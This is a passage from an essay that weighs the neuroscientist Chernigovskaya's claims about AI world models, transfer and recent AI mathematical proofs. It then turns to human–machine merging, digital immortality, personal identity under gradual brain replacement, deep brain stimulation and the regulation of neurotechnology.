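Research on the game Othello tests her claim about pictures of the world more directly. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap, so a single move can change the color of many discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves. They excluded every game with one opening from training, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in those games.

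The model might have done this with statistical tricks. To check, the researchers trained a second program to predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. They then changed that activity so that it represented a disc of the opposite color, and the model made moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. Li compared the model to a crow that listens to a game through a window and calls out legal moves. If you found the position laid out in seeds on its perch, and rearranging the seeds changed its calls, you would stop thinking it was only repeating sounds.

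So it is not always true that a model trained on texts has no picture of the world. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, each in one of three states, and the move list contains everything needed to work out the state of every square. Beckmann and Queloz warn against extending the result to an open-ended, noisy world. Even in Othello, the model seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because cruder rules were enough by then.

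Large language models may well have pictures like this, good in some places and missing in others. That would fit another of Chernigovskaya's examples, in which AI drafts a competent legal opinion that cites something that doesn't exist.

### Carrying knowledge to new ground

AI results from late 2026 bear on her claim about transfer. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation is as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a certificate from Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

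Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her. In messages on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of spreading information out so that errors can be detected. This one was neither of the two familiar codes she named, and a system that could only rearrange its human sources would be unlikely to produce it. The result is weaker evidence about transfer between fields, because the work was entirely within mathematics.

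Moshkovitz also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. This is close to compression in Chernigovskaya's sense, although Moshkovitz had to know what to ask.

In November Levent Alpöge announced that he had got Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. A computer can check every line without anyone understanding the proof. That April, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) had opened his essay *The fall of the theorem economy* with Bill Thurston's remark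 that "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Chernigovskaya could say the same. But the proof's length doesn't show that the models lacked the main idea, since Lean requires every small step even when the author has that idea.

Neither proof shows whether a system can apply what it knows in a different field. Beckmann and Queloz draw a related distinction between applying a rule fixed in training, as the addition network does, and working out a new rule for an unfamiliar kind of problem. The new code suggests that AI can work out new rules within mathematics. But a system could do that and still be poor at recognizing that an idea from one field solves a problem in another.

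Chalmers noted in his address that researchers had found it surprisingly easy to adapt the internal representations of text-only models for physical action, with only brief further training. A model that adapts this easily has probably learned something useful about bodies and space from text alone, though it may still act clumsily.

Chernigovskaya may still be right that AI is weak at transfer. But failures at transfer would not show that AI has no picture of the world, since a patchy picture would also produce them.

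### Similar results by different routes

None of this means that human and artificial intelligence are coming to work alike. Черниговская (2021) discussed AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. It beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Commentators called its style "alien" because neither people nor earlier programs played that way. Five years later, Moshkovitz called the new code "some alien craziness".

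Musk proposes merging with AI as it grows stronger, while Chernigovskaya drew a lesson from it for brain science. She wrote that people might or might not have found AlphaZero's strategies after another couple of thousand years of playing Go. If they would not have, neuroscientists may be looking in the brain only for the kinds of thinking they already know about.

The addition network is a small example of this. A person who adds 55 and 71 and subtracts 113 gets the same answer as the network, but the network adds angles on five circles at once so that wrong answers cancel out. Beckmann and Queloz think large models differ from people in a similar way, using memorized fragments, rough shortcuts and general rules side by side.

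The best evidence of likeness in Chalmers's address is a finding by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues that a model trained only on text arranges colors internally in almost the same pattern as a model that has also processed images. But both are machines, so to show that AI is coming to resemble people, researchers would have to make the same comparison with human brains and repeat it as the models improve.

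## Plans to merge people with machines and the risk to personal identity

The argument for merging with AI depends only on the prediction that machines will become more capable than humans, whether or not they think as humans do. The mathematical results of late 2026 have made that prediction easier to believe.

### The case for merging

The best-known version of the argument comes from Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI. Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), predicted that superhuman AI would arrive unless people destroyed themselves first. If two species both want to be dominant, he reasoned, they will come into conflict, because only one of them can be. He wanted people and machines to form "one team" instead, and called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise humanity might turn out to be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". (A bootloader is a small program that starts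 a computer and then hands over to a bigger one.)

Altman used "merge" for anything from electrodes in the brain to a very close friendship with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun, because people take instructions from their phones and social media feeds determine how they feel. He admitted that he had become extremely addicted to the internet. These examples are odd evidence that a merge is a best case, because they show people losing control of their own attention.

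Altman's argument also assumes that AI will want to dominate, and he gives no reason to expect that. Nor would everyone merge. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he expected some people to "plug in" while many others went on living much as before. If two different kinds of being will fight over dominance, people who plug in may fight with people who don't. Белялетдинов (2019), in the foreword to *Риски биотехнологического улучшения человека* ("Risks of biotechnological human enhancement"), asked whether people whose motives neurotechnology had changed could still share the moral and emotional experience of everyone else. Altman could answer that a rift between two kinds of human is less dangerous than one between humans and a superhuman AI. That is plausible, but merging would still not put everyone on one team.

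Altman also has a business interest in the idea. According to a hostile blog post, *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), OpenAI led an investment in his brain-computer interface startup, Merge Labs, in January 2026.

Elon Musk wants people to be able to keep up with AI. In 2017 he told the writer Tim Urban that people need a faster link to computers because they take in information quickly through their eyes but put it out very slowly through their fingers and thumbs. The neuroscientist Christof Koch has also suggested implants for keeping up with machines, and Horgan put this idea to the philosopher Susan Schneider in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*. Dean Ball extends the case to whole societies in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, where he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping its grasp on the world without a faster fusion of people and machines.

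The bottleneck is probably human understanding rather than the speed of data transfer. Someone reading the 17.4 million lines of the Riemann proof at one a second, without sleeping, would need about 200 days. An implant might deliver the lines faster, but its owner would still have to understand them. If the AI worked through the proof and sent only the conclusion, the owner would be little better off than someone reading that conclusion on a screen.

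Russian critics have mostly attacked the goal itself. In *Предательство* ("Betrayal"), Шабаева (2026) is sure the merge will fail but thinks the feverish race toward it is already doing harm. In October 2026 Valery Fadeev, head of the presidential human rights council, called it naive and harmful to imagine that brain chips will make people perfect, Москва 24 reported. Neither objection rebuts Altman's claim that the alternatives are worse.

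### Consciousness on a flash drive

Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Altman's merge would keep the living person, but some transhumanists hope to do without the body altogether. The Russian Transhumanist Movement (Российское Трансгуманистическое Движение) claims more than 5,000 members and seeks immortality for everyone. Its projects include cyborgization, digital immortality and head transplants. The Russian media owner Dmitry Itskov started a ten-year project called "Avatar" to put human brains into robots, and hoped eventually to upload minds "somehow", as the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong put it.

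Chernigovskaya told RT (2019) that digital immortality is unattainable. She said people would have to transfer "a fully functioning personality", not just a set of memories, to a storage device. It would also be hard to choose when to make the recording, because the brain's network changes constantly and a dying brain no longer works well.

She is harsher in an undated interview, *Биологическое бессмертие недостижимо* ("Biological immortality is unattainable"), where she calls the transhumanist promise of consciousness on a flash drive a deception. She says a recording would have to include every smell and movement, even the taste of lipstick and the feel of sandpaper, and that the information would keep changing. She also says that everything people think and feel depends on their bodies, and asks what a human would be like as an octopus. The copy in circulation doesn't list the original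 publisher, so it is weaker evidence of her views than the RT article, but she makes the same argument about timing in both.

She is right about the present. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, hundreds of scientists took six years to map a fly's brain, which is the size of a poppy seed, and researchers expect a mouse's to take another 10 to 15. But Olga Ivashkina, who studies memory at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, told RT that digital immortality is possible in theory, in the distant future. To show that it will never happen, Chernigovskaya would have to identify an obstacle that more time and better equipment could not remove.

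The fact that people constantly change doesn't seem to be an obstacle to copying them. A person who forgets the hour before a concussion is still the same person, so a copy would not fail just because it was an hour out of date. No one keeps every detail from one day to the next, either. In *Digital Immortality*, Turchin looks for the facts that best predict how a person would behave, which is far less work than recording everything.

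Poddiakov (2013), in *Can We Copy the Mind?*, makes a better argument from change. In his view, a mind cannot persist without running, and the copy will drift away from the original once it runs. If so, the copy would soon differ from the person who paid for it. This raises the problem of personal identity, or what makes someone the same person over time despite changes in body and mind.

### If the brain is the mind

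Chernigovskaya's book with Konstantin Anokhin offers another reason for doubt, because they equate brain and mind, though less definitely than it may appear. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, they agree to translate the Russian *razum* as "mind" but call this a convention, and people take "mind" to mean reason, consciousness, the psyche or even the brain.

Anokhin's own theory describes the brain as a "cognitome", a hypernetwork of neurons. In an ordinary network each link joins two cells. In his hypernetwork the units are whole groups of neurons that share a piece of experience, such as recognizing a particular face, and one neuron can belong to many groups. Twenty neurons can form 190 pairs, but the number of possible groups of two or more is

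$$2^{20} - 20 - 1 = 1{,}048{,}555.$$

(Each neuron is either in a group or out of it, which gives 2²⁰ combinations, and the subtraction removes the 20 single neurons and the empty group.) Only a tiny fraction of these groups would mean anything, and someone with only a wiring diagram would have to work out which ones.

This suggests that a brain is harder to alter or copy. An electrode that changes one cell may disturb every memory that involves the cell. Anyone copying a brain would have to reproduce the groups as well as the connections, although a copy with every connection at exactly the right strength might reproduce the groups automatically.

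The consequences for identity depend on how strictly one equates the mind with the brain. If a person's mind is one particular brain, no copy can be that person, however good it is. The looser reading, which fits Chernigovskaya's August lecture better, allows a machine to have a mind, but having the same mental content as a person doesn't make a copy that person.

### One percent at a time

Schneider said in TNW's *Implanting AI chips in your mind could cause you to lose yourself* (2019) that if the mind is just the brain, a full merger with AI wouldn't work. She suspects that supporters of such a merger think of the self as a program. She accepts that a few chips would do no great harm, but she thinks replacing healthy brain tissue with chips could at some point end the person's life.

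Suppose a surgeon replaces one percent of someone's original brain each month with chips that do the same job. The patient goes home after every operation, and neither the patient nor the family notices a difference. After 100 months no nerve cells remain. If the original person has gone, when did that happen? Schneider, drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit, asks whether the line would fall at 15 percent or at 75, and finds any choice arbitrary. That doesn't refute Chernigovskaya, because a change can be real without a sharp line, just as a man can go bald even though no single lost hair makes him bald.

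Someone who believes in psychological continuity would reply that nobody has gone. Razeev (2021), in *Personal Identity and False Memories*, lists memory as the basis of one of the two main approaches to personal identity. Parfit used a broader version that also counts intentions and traits of character. He distinguished connectedness, which means direct psychological links between a person at two different times, from continuity, which needs only an unbroken chain of strong connections. A patient with perfect chips keeps both connectedness and continuity.

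With slightly imperfect chips, the two come apart. Say each operation destroys 5 percent of whatever links remain to the person who first walked in. After *n* operations the share left is

$$0.95^{\,n}.$$

Each month's patient keeps 95 percent of the previous month's links, so there is no break in continuity from one month to the next. But fewer than half of the original links survive 14 operations, and only about 0.6 percent survive 100. On the continuity view, the patient is still the same person, despite remembering almost nothing about agreeing to the first operation. The view isn't absurd, since something similar happens to people between the ages of 4 and 80. But it would do little to reassure a patient who wanted to go on loving the same people.

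The surgeon could also keep the old tissue and reassemble it. Two people would then have a claim to be the patient, and at most one could be right. Parfit concluded that the links matter, rather than identity itself. In an interview with Nautilus about Ray Kurzweil's hopes for uploading, Schneider said that if AIs that seem conscious are not, an uploaded mind might not be conscious either. Even if they are conscious, she said, the upload might not be you.

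Asking the patient could not show whether the original person survived, because a perfect replacement would give the same answers. If Schneider is right, a healthy person has far more to lose than someone about to die.

### Personality after deep brain stimulation

Surgeons have never replaced a healthy brain with chips, but for decades they have placed electrodes deep in the brains of people with Parkinson's disease. In this treatment, called deep brain stimulation, steady pulses from the electrodes reduce tremor and stiffness. It leaves nearly all of the brain in place, so it can't test Schneider's argument, but it helps show whether signals from a device can change someone's personality.

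Some patients with brain implants feel that they are no longer themselves. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's before and after surgery to implant electrodes for brain stimulation, and reported in 2006 that many moved much better but had trouble recognizing themselves. In a Dutch case from 2004, stimulation made a man manic, but without it he was lucid and bedridden. His doctors switched the device off and asked him to choose, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

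The general claim that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality is more popular than the evidence warrants. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles for *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018). They found a growing number of ethicists writing about altered personalities but very few first-hand studies of patients. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also affect mood and self-control, so researchers need to compare patients who had the operation with similar patients who didn't. Gilbert's team still regarded the reported changes as a serious ethical concern and wanted more research.

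The Dutch patient was presumably the same person throughout by Parfit's standard, since his memories and plans carried over. That doesn't settle which wishes the doctors should have followed if he had wanted one thing while manic and another while lucid. They asked him with the device off, which seems right because the pulses could not influence his answer then.

### An implant that writes signals

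Chernigovskaya said in a lecture in August that a hallucinated world seems as reliable to the person in it as the real one does to everyone else, НИА Нижний Новгород reported. She was not talking about implants, but by inference her remark applies to any device that writes signals into the brain. If the signals were good enough, the device could show its owner something false that looked just like everything else. In the same lecture she said that telling fakes from genuine information increasingly takes serious expertise. Experts can examine a fake video, but only the person with the implant can see what it shows them.

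False memories would be worse, because a person can't go back and check the past. In 2019 Chernigovskaya told RT that it is possible to affect memory "chemically, physically or technologically", and pointed out that even without any device, people remember things that never happened. By then, Ivashkina's laboratory had directly evoked some memories, but only in mice. She warned that without ethical safeguards, people might one day be unable to tell implanted memories from genuine ones. If identity depends on memory, anyone who controlled such an implant could tamper with part of what makes its owner the same person over time.

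Chernigovskaya's claim doesn't hold for all hallucinations, however. Some people who lose their sight begin to see vivid figures and patterns, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome. Most of them know that the figures aren't there, because their judgment is intact and they feel nothing when they reach out. An implant that produced false images would therefore be less dangerous than one that interfered with its owner's sense of what is real. Manufacturers could reduce both risks by storing a complete log of the implant's pulses outside the owner's head, where a doctor could compare it with what the owner reports.

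### Rules for brain devices

In St Petersburg University's *RIA Novosti* (2024), Chernigovskaya called a portable mind-reading scanner unnecessary and even dangerous. Chile addressed the privacy risk in 2021 by amending its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected through a headset from Guido Girardi, a former senator. The protection therefore extends to devices worn outside the skull, which far more people are likely to use than implants.

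She also said in that interview that people must not lose control of programs whose creators sometimes don't understand them. Rules on neurotechnology barely address this worry because it is about AI in general. They do address people's control over their own minds, which Белялетдинов considers the key philosophical problem of neurotechnology. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation that calls for informed consent and advises against non-therapeutic use in children.

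Chernigovskaya worries less about inequality than others do. Asked in the undated interview whether the rich would buy health, youth and incredible intelligence while the poor went on aging and dying, she said she thought not, because rich people get bored. But boredom doesn't affect what they could buy. Nidhal Guessoum, a professor at the American University of Sharjah, has warned that only the richest will be able to upgrade themselves, according to RT. In *TechnoBrainBodies-in-Cultures*, Schmitz (2021) asks whose brains transhumanists mean to improve, and found three women among 32 first authors in an admittedly unsystematic sample of studies on brain-computer interfaces. UNESCO asks governments in its recommendation to keep neurotechnology affordable, but the recommendation doesn't give anyone a right to an implant.

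Lawyers also face the problem of the arbitrary line. Irina Krylatova, who directs a center for bioethics and law at the Ural State Law University, told TASS that people still dispute when a human becomes a "biorobot", and that lawmakers would need doctors to help them find a starting point. If Schneider is right that any percentage is arbitrary, doctors won't find that point by counting chips. Lawmakers could instead regulate what they can check, such as whether a surgeon can remove the device and whether its owner agreed to each new function.
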